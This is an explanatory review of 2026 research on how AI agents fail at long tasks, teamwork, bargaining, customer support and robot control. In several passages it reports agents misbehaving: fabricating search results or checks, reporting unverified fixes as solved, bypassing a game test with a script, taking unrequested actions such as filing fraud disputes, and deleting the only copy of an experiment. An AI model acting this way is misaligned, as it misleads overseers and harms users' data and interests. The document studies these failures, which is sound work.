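Some agents fail long tasks because they run out of time. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 tasks in a terminal, a text window for typing commands to a computer. Typical tasks start with a deliberately broken project, such as a program that should detect extreme events in climate data or rebuild tables from scanned pages. The agent has to find and fix the faults, usually within 90 minutes. Hidden tests then score each part of the work, and most of the credit comes from cases the agent has not seen.

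Grok 4.5 did best, reaching at least 95% of the available score on 28.3% of tasks and a perfect score on 19.6%. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 followed, each reaching the 95% threshold on 15.2% of tasks, and the average over all models was 6.4%. The test included no Claude models. Scores were low partly because the researchers kept adjusting the tasks until they were challenging for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

In 79% of the unsuccessful runs, the agent was still working when time ran out. These runs were mostly far from finished, with average scores between 0.10 and 0.35 depending on the model. Li and colleagues conclude that the benchmark measures speed as well as skill. With a longer limit, some of these runs would presumably succeed, but the results do not show how many. The results also cannot settle the dispute over length, because they use a fixed limit on machine time and do not compare it with a range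 of human task lengths.

A smaller group, 124 runs, ended because the agent chose to stop. In 14 of them, the agent had earned at least three quarters of the score but had not met the standard for success. Seven models stopped early on the same legal task with scores between 0.80 and 0.87, each with about 20 minutes left. More time would not have helped these agents, because they did not recognise that the work was incomplete.

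### The same operation on a longer list

The most direct way to test length is to keep each operation the same and increase how many the model must perform. *Staying on Task* (Willette, Puvvada and Ginsburg, 2026) did this with four kinds of simple work: arithmetic, sorting identifiers, looking up words in a dictionary and rearranging tables. A line might contain the sum 5 + 6, which the model has to copy with the answer 11 before going on to the next line. The documents ranged from about 4,000 to 128,000 tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of one), counting input and output together.

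The average accuracy of seven models with publicly available weights fell by 62.8% from the shortest documents to the longest. The best model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, got 90.9% of items correct on the shortest documents and 55.4% on the longest. It processed 41 of the 240 longest documents without error.

The share of correct lines fell as the lists grew longer, which simple compounding of errors cannot explain. If a model had the same chance of an error on every line, a longer list would be less likely to be perfect, but the share of correct lines would stay the same. Part of the decline comes from the scoring, because one omission in a list without line numbers can make every later answer count as wrong. The outputs also suggest that the models lost their place, since when sorting they often produced a correctly ordered list of the wrong identifiers.

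Length affected some operations more than others. In the longest documents, DeepSeek V4 Flash still got 96.1% of the arithmetic right, but only 26.2% of the table work. The models tested had no tools and had been told not to reason before answering. An agent could write a short program to sort the whole list and avoid most of the difficulty. This would not work for many office tasks, because each item needs a judgement that is hard to reduce to a rule. For long jobs, Willette and colleagues recommend giving every item a stable number, saving the output in sections and splitting the work into simpler parts.

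### What the scores leave out

A completed task can leave damage that the score does not reflect. In one OSWorld 2.0 task, an agent uploaded a software project but included a file containing a secret access key. In another, the agent saw that the computer had about 398 megabytes of free space and downloaded 372 megabytes of audio anyway, which filled the disk. OSWorld 2.0 checks for such side effects separately on some tasks. Someone deciding whether to let an agent act alone would need those results as well as the completion rate.

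Agents can also pass a test without using the skill it was meant to measure. One OSWorld 2.0 task required playing a browser game in which obstacles approach a running dinosaur. GPT-5.5 added a script to the page, and the script read the obstacles from the image and pressed the keys. The score therefore doesn't show that the model can react to a moving screen, though the script might be a clever solution in an ordinary office. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 bypassed the visible interface in about a third of the 216 runs examined, sometimes by forcing applications to close.

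Both benchmarks also give the agent a prepared assignment. The freelance projects come with a complete brief, and the simulated user in OSWorld 2.0 already has the relevant facts. Neither benchmark tests whether an agent can work out what a client wants over weeks of conversation, or keep a project going when colleagues disagree.

Published descriptions of these benchmarks can go out of date within months. Epoch AI's page puts Remote Labor Index scores in the low single digits. That was accurate while Claude Opus 4.6 led with 4.17%, but Fable 5's July result was nearly four times as high.

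## What failed runs show about where errors begin

A completion rate does not show why runs failed. To find out, researchers read whole trajectories and work backwards from the failure. In their November 2026 study of 95 failed runs, Wang and colleagues look for the step where the error entered, the later steps that relied on it, any evidence that contradicted it, and how an agent or tool responded. They also judge which safeguards could have caught the error.

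Their worked example is the run described earlier in which an agent renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and then waited 81 turns for a reply. The run lasted 22 minutes and used Amazon's Nova Pro model. The agent had administrator rights, and its second browser action opened the page for managing users. After renaming the account, it guessed two web addresses for the code and tried two web searches. It wrote to another colleague, Mike Chen, only after all of these failed, and it addressed him as Alex.

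The error began when the agent decided to rename the account, and the waiting followed from that. The screen showed two signs of the mistake. The staff directory now listed two Alex Turners, and the message header had Mike Chen's name. Wang and colleagues suggest a rule against editing the directory during this task, a check of the recipient before each message, and a limit on identical waiting turns, after which the agent has to ask for help.

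### Ninety-five failed runs

The 95 runs, which do not include the renamed account, come from two public collections released in 2025. Of these, 88 involve two systems that answer research questions with a team of LLM agents. In Magentic-One, an orchestrator directs agents that browse the web, read files and write code. In CaptainAgent, a manager assembles a group of expert agents for each question.

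In those 88 runs, the error began at a median of 18% of the way through, and the failure appeared much later. Across all 95 runs, the most common origin was a wrong decision by an agent that had adequate information (40 runs). In another 25, an agent made something up, such as a search result or a check it had never performed. In 10, an agent misread or dropped something it had observed.

In 68 of the 95 runs (72%), the trajectory contained evidence of the error before the run failed. Agents acted on it in only seven of those runs. In 60 of them (88%), an agent had the evidence but either never mentioned it (41 runs) or acknowledged it and carried on (19). One checking agent noted that some distances to gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the error. Typically, the agents made a new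 plan that changed the next action but was based on the same false belief, so they soon got stuck in the same way again.

Because the study covers only failed runs, the 88% is not the rate at which agents ignore evidence in general.

Claude, an LLM, did all the annotation, with one instance reading each run, and the researchers have no figures for how closely people would agree with it. They did compare its results with existing human labels for the 88 runs, which mark the step that would have prevented the failure if corrected. Claude placed the start of the error within one step of the human label in 59% of runs. It chose an earlier step than the label in 37 runs, usually because a plan already contained the wrong assumption that the later step acted on, and a later step in 11 runs. The systems studied are also older than the agents now leading the benchmarks, so the percentages may not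 hold for current agents.

### After the first mistake

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* uses better labels and newer models. It covers 2,518 runs of software repair, terminal work and biological data analysis by models from the Claude, GPT-5, Gemini and other families. Two people independently marked the first mistake in each run. Their agreement on the step was 0.73 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

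After a first mistake, agents solved the task in only 30.5% of runs. In 38.5% of runs, LLM judges found no acknowledgement of the mistake in the agents' later reasoning. Unless the environment reported a problem, agents noticed the mistake in only about one run in seven.

Mistakes also came in clusters, which is one reason the simple compounding formula fails. In software repair, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In terminal work, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Hard stretches of a task could explain part of this, because they can cause several mistakes in a row without one leading to the next.

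Agents that noticed a mistake did not always fix it. In software work, agents failed to catch the error through their own reasoning in 76% of cases, yet they solved the task 72% of the time. The researchers credit failing tests and error messages, which revealed errors the agents had overlooked. In terminal work, agents usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of tasks. They had less feedback on whether a fix had worked, though the tasks may also have been harder. The researchers call these recovery results directional and still mark some analyses in the preprint as pending.

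In about 43% of failed runs, the failure built up over several weak decisions and had no single turning point. Wang and colleagues' method requires one main starting point per run, so it may make a gradual failure look as if it had a clear beginning.

The human labels can also be used to test how well LLMs find errors. The best of six leading models identified the exact first mistake in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. Claude Opus 4.6 identified it in 7.2% and 24.6%. These results are a reason to treat the Claude annotations of the 95 runs cautiously. The comparison is not exact, because Claude had a detailed protocol for those annotations and many of the 95 runs were much shorter.

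### Which failures longer tasks bring out

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) deliberately lengthened tasks in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* Their benchmark, HORIZON, measures a task's length as the fewest actions that could complete it. Finding and buying headphones for under $200 has a length of eight actions, even if an agent takes more by repeating a failed click. The researchers lengthen operating-system and database tasks by adding steps that the agent cannot skip, such as another permission check or filter. For web and simulated robot tasks, they combine several independent jobs into one.

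GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet, both 2025 models, produced more than 3,100 trajectories. As tasks got longer, success declined slowly at first and then dropped sharply. The sharp drop came after only a slight increase in length in web and robot tasks, and later in the other two domains. An LLM judge then sorted the failures into seven categories, and a single run could fall into more than one.

| Category | Example |
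|---|---|
| Environment | Someone renames a database's columns, and the agent keeps writing queries for the old names. |
| Instruction | A robot has to put a block in the *mismatching* bowl but puts it in the matching one. |
| False assumption | An agent changing file permissions assumes that the user owns certain files and never checks. |
| Planning | An agent moving a database deletes the backup before the transfer is complete. |
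| Catastrophic forgetting | An agent that has to buy a new product later adds a refurbished one to the cart. |
| Accumulated errors | An early table wrongly includes deleted records, and every later analysis uses that table. |
| Memory limitation | An agent scrolling through a list of contributors loses the earlier counts when the text exceeds its context window. |

Forgetting and memory limitation look alike to an observer but need different fixes. In the shopping example, the requirement was still in the model's context, so a larger context window would not have helped, but a reminder just before the purchase might have. In the contributors example, the numbers were no longer in the context, so the agent would have needed to save them elsewhere.

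Wang, Bai and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures become dominant as tasks get longer. Their evidence is stronger for planning than for memory. The two memory categories, memory limitation and forgetting, make up at most 27.5% of the failures, a figure that also includes false assumptions. The researchers chart failures by domain, not by task length, so the chart shows which failures are common in their tests but not how the mix changes with length. Some change would also follow from how the categories are defined, since an agent is unlikely to overflow its context window in a short task.

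The labels are moderately reliable. Two experts who classified 40 failed runs agreed with a kappa of 0.61. The LLM judge and one human annotator reached 0.84, also on 40 runs. The lower figure is a better guide to how clear the categories are, because close agreement with one person may only show that the judge draws the category boundaries where that person does.

### Failures of checking

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) divides failures differently. Its Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) lists 14 failure modes in three groups: problems in how developers set up the system, misalignment between agents, and poor checking of the result. Cemri and colleagues developed the list by closely analysing 150 runs, then built a collection of more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven systems. The models included GPT-4 and Claude 3, which are older than those in HORIZON.

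In one run, HyperAgent, a team of programming agents, checked its work poorly while trying to fix a slider that blocked other controls in a plotting program. One agent ran a test that opened an interactive window, which it could not operate, and the only output was an unrelated message about fonts. The agent still reported the problem as solved and said the output was "just an example". The planning agent then declared the fix tested and ended the task.

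*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) applied MAST to 310 runs in which an agent diagnosed faults in IT systems. Failed runs averaged 2.6 failure modes for the strongest model, Gemini 3 Flash, and 5.3 for the weakest, GPT-OSS-120B. Loss of conversation history affected 24% of GPT-OSS-120B's runs and none of Gemini 3 Flash's.

Some of MAST's failure modes, such as repeating steps, were harmless in this work. A third model, Kimi K2, repeated steps in more than 90% of its successful runs. An operator may well read the same measurement several times to see whether a service is recovering.

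Incorrect verification was much more closely associated with failure. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) reports it in 66% of Gemini 3 Flash's failed runs and 14% of its successful ones. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 94% and 50%. Reviewers of OSWorld 2.0 runs found that agents often stopped before finishing or properly checking their work.

MAST is narrower than its name suggests. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that it is based on agents that share one orchestrator and workspace. Several of its failure modes, including the loss of conversation history, do not apply to teams in which each agent keeps its own context.

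### Why a label does not prove a cause

Incorrect verification is associated with failure partly because of how the label is defined. An agent that approves a wrong diagnosis has verified incorrectly, whatever led to the diagnosis, so failed runs will tend to have this label even if better checking would not have prevented the failure. Sebin and colleagues call incorrect verification the strongest predictor of failure, but in the same article they list it among the failures from which an agent can recover.

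One label can also cover several causes. Claude gave the label "incorrect verification" to 44 of the 95 runs. The original error was a wrong decision in 16 of them, a fabrication in 16, a garbled handover between agents in six, a misread observation in four and a defective brief in two. Requiring a source for every fact might stop the fabrications, but it would do little about a garbled handover, because a checker could confirm every fact and still approve an answer to the wrong question.

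Even human annotators can blame the wrong part of the system. While reading the Magentic-One runs, Wang and colleagues noticed that many ended when the model provider's content filter rejected a request from the orchestrator. A text search of the full collection found this crash in 26 of 58 runs. In 25 of them, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The annotators blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of those 25 runs. In some of these, an agent may have made an earlier mistake, but correcting it would not have prevented the crash.

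To establish a cause, researchers have to change one thing and run the agent again. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers gave models the knowledge and plan they needed, then inserted wrong answers into the record of earlier steps. Accuracy on later steps fell, which is good evidence that errors can lead to more errors. The counts of failure modes are not backed by this kind of test.

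### Comparing the remedies

Claude also judged which safeguards might have reached the error in each of the 95 runs. A run could count for more than one.

| Safeguard | How it works | Runs |
|---|---|---:|
| Independent judge | Another reviewer reads the evidence that the agent did not use. | 70 |
| Fixed acceptance criteria | The goal, limits and standard of success are fixed before work starts. | 64 |
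| Rereading the environment | The agent checks a belief against the current state of files, pages or systems before acting on it. | 41 |
| Restoring a checkpoint | The agent returns to its state just before the error. | 35 |

These are judgements about old runs, since nobody reran the agents with the safeguards in place. The figure for independent judges is probably the most optimistic, because it assumes the judge recognises the error. In the tests on human-labelled software runs, Claude Opus 4.6 caught only 32% of the failures. GPT-5.5 caught 82%, but about two in five of the runs it flagged were correct.

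A judge trained to assess individual steps can do better. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* describes a small model, Scout, that was trained on labelled steps and then used to choose the best of several attempts at each task. This raised success from 81.8% to 90.2% on a benchmark of terminal tasks, but only from 75.6% to 78.0% on software repair. This remedy has been tested, unlike the judgements about the 95 runs. It works only when the agent can attempt a task several times and discard the failures, which is impossible if each attempt sends an email or makes a payment.

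In a fifth of the CaptainAgent runs, the error occurred at the start, when the manager gave its team the wrong task. Fixed acceptance criteria that state the goal in writing would let a later checker compare the answer with the original request. They would not help if the person who wrote the request had left something out.

Checking the environment again gives an agent new evidence rather than another opinion on the old evidence. For IT work, Sebin and colleagues recommend preventing an agent from ending a run until a tool confirms success, for example that an alert has cleared. The high success rate in software repair, where tests gave agents this kind of feedback, is consistent with that advice. Checking helps less when the environment has no clear signal of success, as with a legal argument or an ambiguous expense policy.

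Checkpoints would have been enough in just over a third of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the brief or the stopping rule, so the agent would probably have repeated it after a restart. In one terminal run that counted as solved, an agent short of disk space deleted the only copy of a long-running experiment. Restoring the agent's own state would not have helped, but a check before the deletion could have saved the data.

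## Experiments with several agents, users or interests

What an agent must do when it works with others depends on what each party wants, what each knows and who can act. The agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner" needed a fact that only a colleague had. Two agents may share a goal while each has half the facts. A support agent may have to guide a customer, because only the customer can restart the phone. A buyer's agent and a seller's agent want different prices, so neither should tell the other everything it knows.

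### The collaboration tax

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, measured how much a model loses when it has to share a task with a copy of itself. For a model $M$ and a task $T$,

$$\text{tax}(M,T) = s_{\text{solo}}(M,T) - s_{\text{pair}}(M,T),$$

where $s_{\text{solo}}$ is the average score of one copy that sees all the information, and $s_{\text{pair}}$ is the average score of two copies that each see half of it and exchange messages. Dividing the tax by $s_{\text{solo}}$ gives the loss as a share of the single copy's score.

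Suppose Ana is free from 9 to 11, Ben is free from 10 to 12, and they need an hour together. An agent that sees both calendars can pick 10 o'clock immediately. An agent that sees only Ana's calendar could just as well pick 9, and one that sees only Ben's could just as well pick 11, so the two agents have to exchange times to find the slot that works. One task in the study is a larger version of this problem, with several meetings and time zones, and the score is the share of meetings placed in a workable slot. If a single copy places four meetings out of four and a pair places three, the tax is 1 − 0.75 = 0.25.

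The study covered 11 models and 32 tasks, including mazes, questions about family trees and logic puzzles, with 50 runs for each combination of model, task and set-up. One agent with full information can usually solve these tasks, so a pair's low score is mostly due to the conversation rather than the puzzle. On average, pairs scored 28% lower than the single copy. Every model's score fell most on spatial tasks such as mazes, where one wrong square makes the rest of the path wrong, and least on scheduling and similar puzzles.

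The weakest models lost about half their score, and Sun and colleagues report that the loss shrinks steadily as models become more capable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro did better in pairs than alone on the scheduling tasks. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, two of the strongest models in the test, date from 2025, so the 28% average probably overstates the loss for the best models now available.

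The researchers also gave one agent both halves, in the same partial form a pair would receive. It kept 93% to 99% of its full-information score. The models could therefore combine the halves, and at least 80% of the loss came from having to combine them through conversation. When nothing is confidential and all the material fits in one context window, giving everything to one agent is likely to work better than dividing it between two.

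### Where the conversations fail

An LLM described what had gone wrong in 700 failed conversations, and Sun and colleagues sorted the descriptions into four stages:

- Agents invent facts. On a street map, one copy of Claude Sonnet 4.5 swapped rows and columns and listed walls that did not exist. Its partner corrected other coordinates but never questioned the walls.
- Agents do not ask for what they lack. Two copies of GPT-4o mini held six clues each to a logic puzzle. They announced clues one at a time, never requested a missing one, and got 1 of 12 entries right.
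- Agents do not combine their views. Two copies of DeepSeek-V4-Pro ended a maze task after four messages, having agreed on a single step.
- Agents do not recheck the answer. In another maze, one copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro drew a combined map with a wall beside the starting point, proposed a route through that wall, and submitted it in the same message. Its partner had no chance to object.

At least two of these stages were present in 67% of failed runs, and none in 13%. An LLM assigned the labels. Four human experts who labelled a sample agreed only moderately on whether an agent had invented a fact (a kappa of 0.40).

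Changing these behaviours gave better evidence that they cause failures. The researchers added four instructions to the prompt: name the source of every figure, ask the partner a specific question, write out the combined facts before proposing an answer, and have the partner redo the reasoning before submission. Together these recovered 38% of the tax, with a margin of error of 14 points. Without the last instruction, the other three recovered 10%, which could be chance. With all four, conversations shortened from an average of 18.2 turns to 15.9, although each run contained more text.

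Part of the tax therefore depends on communication rules. The experiment cannot show whether the remaining 62% reflects the models' abilities or could be reduced by better instructions.

### Larger teams

*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends the question to teams of up to 100 agents. Each agent receives an equal share of the data, and the team must compute a result that depends on all of it. Some tasks, such as finding the largest number, need only one summary from each agent. Others, such as computing a running total, depend mainly on exchanges between neighbours. The hardest, such as sorting a full list, may require every agent to hear from every other.

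The success rate is the share of agents that submit the correct answer. For comparison, a single agent received all the data that the team had shared. The results below are for GPT-OSS-120B, a model with publicly available weights.

| Type of task | One agent, data for 2 | Team of 2 | Loss | One agent, data for 50 | Team of 50 | Loss |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One summary per agent | 96.7% | 82.0% | 15% | 33.3% | 18.0% | 46% |
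| Exchanges with neighbours | 90.0% | 62.0% | 31% | 30.0% | 6.0% | 80% |
| Exchanges among all agents | 80.0% | 41.0% | 49% | 26.7% | 0% | 100% |

Pairs lost 15% to 49% of the single agent's success rate, and teams of 50 lost 80% to 100% on the two harder types. The amount of data grows with the team, so the single agent also does much worse at the larger size. The 100% loss is a drop from 27% to zero, so the single agent was also failing most of the time.

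DeepSeek-V3.1, the strongest of the three models tested, averaged 61% in pairs and 18% in teams of 100. Liu and colleagues tested no closed models because of the cost, so these results do not cover the leading commercial systems.

The agents often organised themselves sensibly. For example, when looking for the largest number, nearly all of them sent their results to one agent, which is efficient. On the hardest tasks, having such a leader made the results worse because it had too much data to process.

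Liu and colleagues conclude that agents are good at communicating and poor at combining what they have gathered, but their count of failures supports only part of this. Of about 300 runs they examined, 112 included an agent that submitted an answer before it had enough information, and 86 included an agent that received all the data and still computed the wrong answer. In one run, an agent answered 208 after hearing from 28 of 100 agents, when the correct answer was 114. A harness could prevent that mistake by refusing any answer until every agent had reported, but this would not help an agent that had all the data and added it up incorrectly.

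### Rules that prevent deadlock

Agents with a shared goal can also block one another. *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) uses a classic computer science problem in which five agents sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each agent needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up the fork on their left at once, nobody can eat and nobody has a reason to let go. Engineers call this deadlock, and it can also happen to programs that compete for shared files or machines.

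When the agents acted simultaneously and could not communicate, Gemini 2.5 Flash deadlocked in 90% of episodes, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55% and GPT-5.2 in 25%. Agents that chose their actions at random deadlocked in only 13%. Copies of the same model in the same position tend to make the same choice, which causes the deadlock, while random choices differ between agents.

The researchers then changed the rules for Gemini 2.5 Flash. One round of messages before each move made almost no difference, with deadlock in 87% of episodes. There was no deadlock in 20 episodes with three rounds, and none when the prompt told alternate agents to reach for opposite forks first. Telling agents to think about what the others would do reduced the rate to 5%. With only 20 episodes, zero deadlocks is compatible with a true rate of up to 16%, still far below 90%.

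Hasan and BusiReddyGari tried the message rounds and the new prompts only on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so their data are too limited to support their claim that every model they tested succeeds under suitable conditions. Claude Opus 4.5 deadlocked in 60% of episodes even when agents moved one at a time, mostly because its copies kept waiting, and that problem might need a different remedy.

The two successful fixes also show different abilities. The fork rule gives the agents a solution that people worked out decades ago, so its success shows that the model can follow a good rule. With three rounds of messages, the agents had to settle on their own arrangement, which is closer to coordination. The extra rounds require four to five times as many model calls, while the rule adds almost no computation.

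### Users who have to act

A support agent may know the right solution but need the customer to carry it out. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests agents in this situation. In one example, a customer reports that mobile data is not working. The agent can look up the account and enable roaming on the line, but only the customer can check the phone's status bar or turn off airplane mode. Another language model plays the customer, using its own tools to operate a simulated phone. The agent succeeds if the service works at the end.

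In June 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on 49% of these telephone tasks, o4-mini on 42% and GPT-4.1 on 34%. Success rates were about 20 points higher when the agent controlled the phone directly. This difference isolates the loss from working through another person, much as the collaboration tax does for two agents.

The simulated customer acts only on the agent's requests, which makes it easier to work with than many real customers, although some versions have little technical knowledge. Barres and colleagues found that it had an error rate of 16% (including 6% for critical errors), so some failed runs were probably not the agent's fault. The simulated customers in the older retail tasks had an error rate of 40%.

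Scores have since risen, and Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that leading models routinely exceed 80% on the telephone tasks and the older retail and airline ones. Sierra, which builds customer-service agents and develops these benchmarks, released a harder banking test in March 2026. The agent must search 698 documents for the right procedures while it talks to the customer. GPT-5.2 completed 25.5% of tasks at the first attempt. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4%, and it succeeded in all four attempts on 20.6% of tasks. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark* lists higher, more recent scores of 51.3% for Qwen3.8 Max and 50.7% for Grok 4.6, though its test settings may differ from Sierra's.

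Models have improved quickly on the telephone tasks, which are better evidence than the banking tasks of how well agents guide a user who has to act. Sierra attributes the difficulty of the banking tasks to finding and applying the bank's rules, so the banking scores do not show that guiding a user is still as hard as it was in 2025. Even when the agent received the relevant documents directly, the best banking result at launch was only about 40%.

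Agents also do worse by voice than in text. Sierra ran its customer-service tasks by voice, where the agent has to cope with interruptions and decide when to speak. The best voice score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, compared with about 85% for the best models in text. Choosing a telephone agent by its text scores would therefore have meant overestimating it.

### Markets and bargaining

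When interests conflict, an agent can complete a transaction and still serve the party it represents badly. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), Microsoft's simulated market, customers' agents choose among offers from businesses' agents. Every model chose the first offer it received 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. In some conditions, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 took the first offer every time.

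Accepting the first offer saves time if the others are no better, but the customer loses money if a better one arrives later. Businesses would also gain more from answering quickly than from cutting prices or improving quality. A rule could remove much of this bias toward first offers. For example, the harness could hold all offers until a deadline and then show them together in random order. The agent would still need to be able to pick the best one.

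*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) describes a similar sensitivity to the opening price. GPT and Gemini models bargained over goods such as a camera. Final prices were generally higher when the seller opened at $550 than at $520, and lower still when the buyer made the first offer. Opening offers also influence people. Some smaller models, including GPT-4o mini, also made concessions for no sensible reason. A firm could reduce the effect of the other side's opening price by instructing its agent to make the first offer, but preventing senseless concessions may require a better model.

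*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) sets out an experiment designed to separate the effects of a model from those of its instructions, which a single bargaining result cannot do. In its supply-chain game, the buyer knows whether demand is high or low and the seller does not. The experiment varies the level of demand, who makes the first offer and how patient each side is, which gives 16 combinations. Economic theory predicts when the two sides should settle and how they should divide the gain, so researchers can compare the agents with a known standard. They can also change the model's capability, its provider and its prompt separately. However, each role has its own prompt, so how the agents split the profit depends on the prompts as well as the models.

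### Instructions and secrets in a shared conversation

A company's support agent has to follow the company's policies and handle the customer's requests, and these can conflict. In one of Sierra's banking tasks, a customer wants to dispute a transaction and raise a credit limit, and the bank's policies affect the order in which the agent must do these. The customer later makes a claim that contradicts policy, and the agent has to refuse it. Failing to refuse would count against the agent, but so would a poor search or a wrong tool call, so the overall score does not measure how often agents obey the wrong party.

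Sierra also found that many models carry out the right actions and then take others without permission. One example is filing a fraud dispute when the task called only for a replacement card. This starts a formal process that nobody requested, although the customer might see it as helpful.

At the bank, policy outranks the customer, but a group conversation may have no such clear order. Suppose a buyer, her manager and a supplier are in a chat with the buyer's purchasing agent. The manager has privately set a limit of $10,000, the buyer wants the deal closed today, and the supplier asks how much the company is willing to pay. The agent has to work out whether the deadline or the limit matters more, and remember not to reveal the limit to the supplier. All the messages may reach the model as one continuous text.

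The instructions that reduced the collaboration tax would do harm here, because an agent that wrote out everything it knew before making a proposal would reveal the limit to the supplier. In the puzzles that measured this tax, both agents want the same answer and lose nothing by sharing all their information, so a low collaboration tax is not evidence that an agent will keep information private.

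None of the experiments above measures how often an agent reveals a secret or follows the wrong person's request. A suitable test would place secrets and conflicting requests in a group conversation and count both leaks and completed tasks, since counting only leaks would favour an agent that refused to speak. Until a given model has been tested this way, the safer design is to keep the secret away from it. For example, a separate program could store the limit and reject any bid above it, while the agent saw only the offers.

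### Ability, rules and human organisations

To separate the effect of a model's ability from that of the rules, researchers have to change one and hold the other fixed. DPBench kept Gemini 2.5 Flash and changed the rules, so the fall in deadlock from 90% to zero is an effect of the rules. The collaboration-tax study gave 11 models the same rules, so the large differences between them reflect ability. Either a weak model or bad rules alone may cause failure, so finding an effect of one does not rule out an effect of the other.

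Comparing different kinds of teams is harder, because one team may also have more information or more tools. In *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) tried to remove this advantage by giving five arrangements of Claude Opus 4.6 the same tools and prompt template to forecast 100 questions from a prediction market. After correction for the number of comparisons, no two arrangements differed significantly. A hundred questions may be too few to detect a modest difference, but the result is a reason to doubt claims that one team structure is generally best.

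In *ToMAS*, Ishfaq and Melo (2026) reviewed 242 failed or flawed runs that the MAST annotations had marked as misalignment between agents. They could isolate a case of one agent failing to account for what another knew in only 39 of them. In another 36, no partner had an identifiable role, knowledge or intention that the agent could have considered. Teaching models to reason about their partners might therefore help with fewer of these failures than the label suggests. The true share could be higher than 39 in 242, because some of the excluded runs were ambiguous.

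Most of the shared-goal experiments use copies of one model, and their results apply only partly to teams of different models. A formula that Sun and colleagues fitted to conversations between copies explained 41% of the variation in the loss when the partners were different models. GPT-5 scored 0.93 without a weaker partner and 0.71 to 0.76 with GPT-4.1 nano, which scored 0.35 without GPT-5. The pair did better than the average of the two, but a user who already had GPT-5 would have been better off without the partner. All the mixed pairs included GPT-4.1 nano, so they provide little evidence about two strong models from different companies.

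These tests also differ from human organisations in that each puzzle has one correct answer and the agents begin with no shared history. Colleagues often know who is likely to have a fact and remember who was wrong last time. They also withhold information, misunderstand one another and approve work without checking it. The collaboration-tax study, Silo-Bench and DPBench report no results for human teams on the same tasks, so a 28% loss for agents is not evidence that people would lose less.

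The rules may carry over better than the percentages. Reaching for opposite forks prevents this kind of deadlock in any group that follows the rule, whether its members are people or programs. An office can also require a source for every figure and an independent recalculation before anyone signs. Only tests in that office would show how much such rules help there, since people may ignore them when busy and the other side in a negotiation has no reason to follow them.

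## Tests of robots that language models direct

An LLM can direct a robot by calling skills that engineers have prepared, such as driving to a point on a map or closing a gripper. It calls them in the same loop that other agents use to call software tools. A vision-language-action model (VLA) instead takes camera images, an instruction and the positions of the robot's joints, and outputs the movements, often about a second's worth at a time. It learns largely from recordings of people operating robots by remote control. According to *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025), companies such as Google DeepMind and Figure combine the two, using an LLM to choose the next action and a VLA to carry it out.

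### One bag of popcorn

Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues (2026), in *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks*, tried both designs in a simulated household. One uses their VLA, which builds on Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model. In the other, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra controls the robot through tools for looking, measuring positions and moving. In one task, making microwave popcorn, the robot has to find the bag, pick it up, put it in the microwave and turn the microwave on.

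Astra locates the bag in a separate step, picking it out in an image and using a tool to get its position. An early version of the tool estimated positions from the image alone, and grasps missed by centimetres until the team switched to depth measurements. A VLA has no separate locating step and can fail by reaching for the spot where the bag stood in its training recordings.

To grasp the bag, Astra sends a target position and an ordinary controller moves the arm there. When nothing blocked the arm, the controller came within a millimetre of its targets, so a missed grasp is more likely to come from a badly chosen target than from the controller. A vision-language-action model (VLA) produces the whole movement, and a small error anywhere in it can push the bag away.

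A camera image can show a bag between a robot's fingers when the robot isn't holding it, so without a further check the robot may start an empty microwave. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (AutoLab, 2026) recommends tracking whether the object moves with the hand. Larchenko and colleagues gave their vision-language-action model (VLA) a simpler rule. If the gripper closes completely at a stage where people rarely closed it completely in the recordings, the rule treats this as a miss and reopens the gripper.

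The robot also has to judge how firmly it is holding the bag. Astra's tools don't report contact or force, so it has to rely on images and finger positions, which may not reveal a weak grip until the bag slips.

A VLA has difficulty recovering from mistakes because the people who made its training recordings mostly succeeded, so the recordings contain almost no examples of recovery. Larchenko and colleagues' 2026 model did recover from some mistakes, for example by picking up a beetroot it had dropped, which they attribute to the variety of its 100 training tasks. An LLM can reason about what went wrong, but AutoLab points out that deciding to try again does not determine how the hand should move differently.

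### Testing the planner alone

Butter-Bench, a test by the company Andon Labs, used a small wheeled robot that can carry an object but not pick one up, so it leaves out grasping. The LLM could drive, turn, take photographs, consult a map and message people. The six tasks included finding a delivery at the entrance, identifying the bag that probably held butter, and taking the butter to someone. Each model attempted each task five times. Three people then did the tasks through a web interface with the same tools, without knowing the tasks or the building beforehand.

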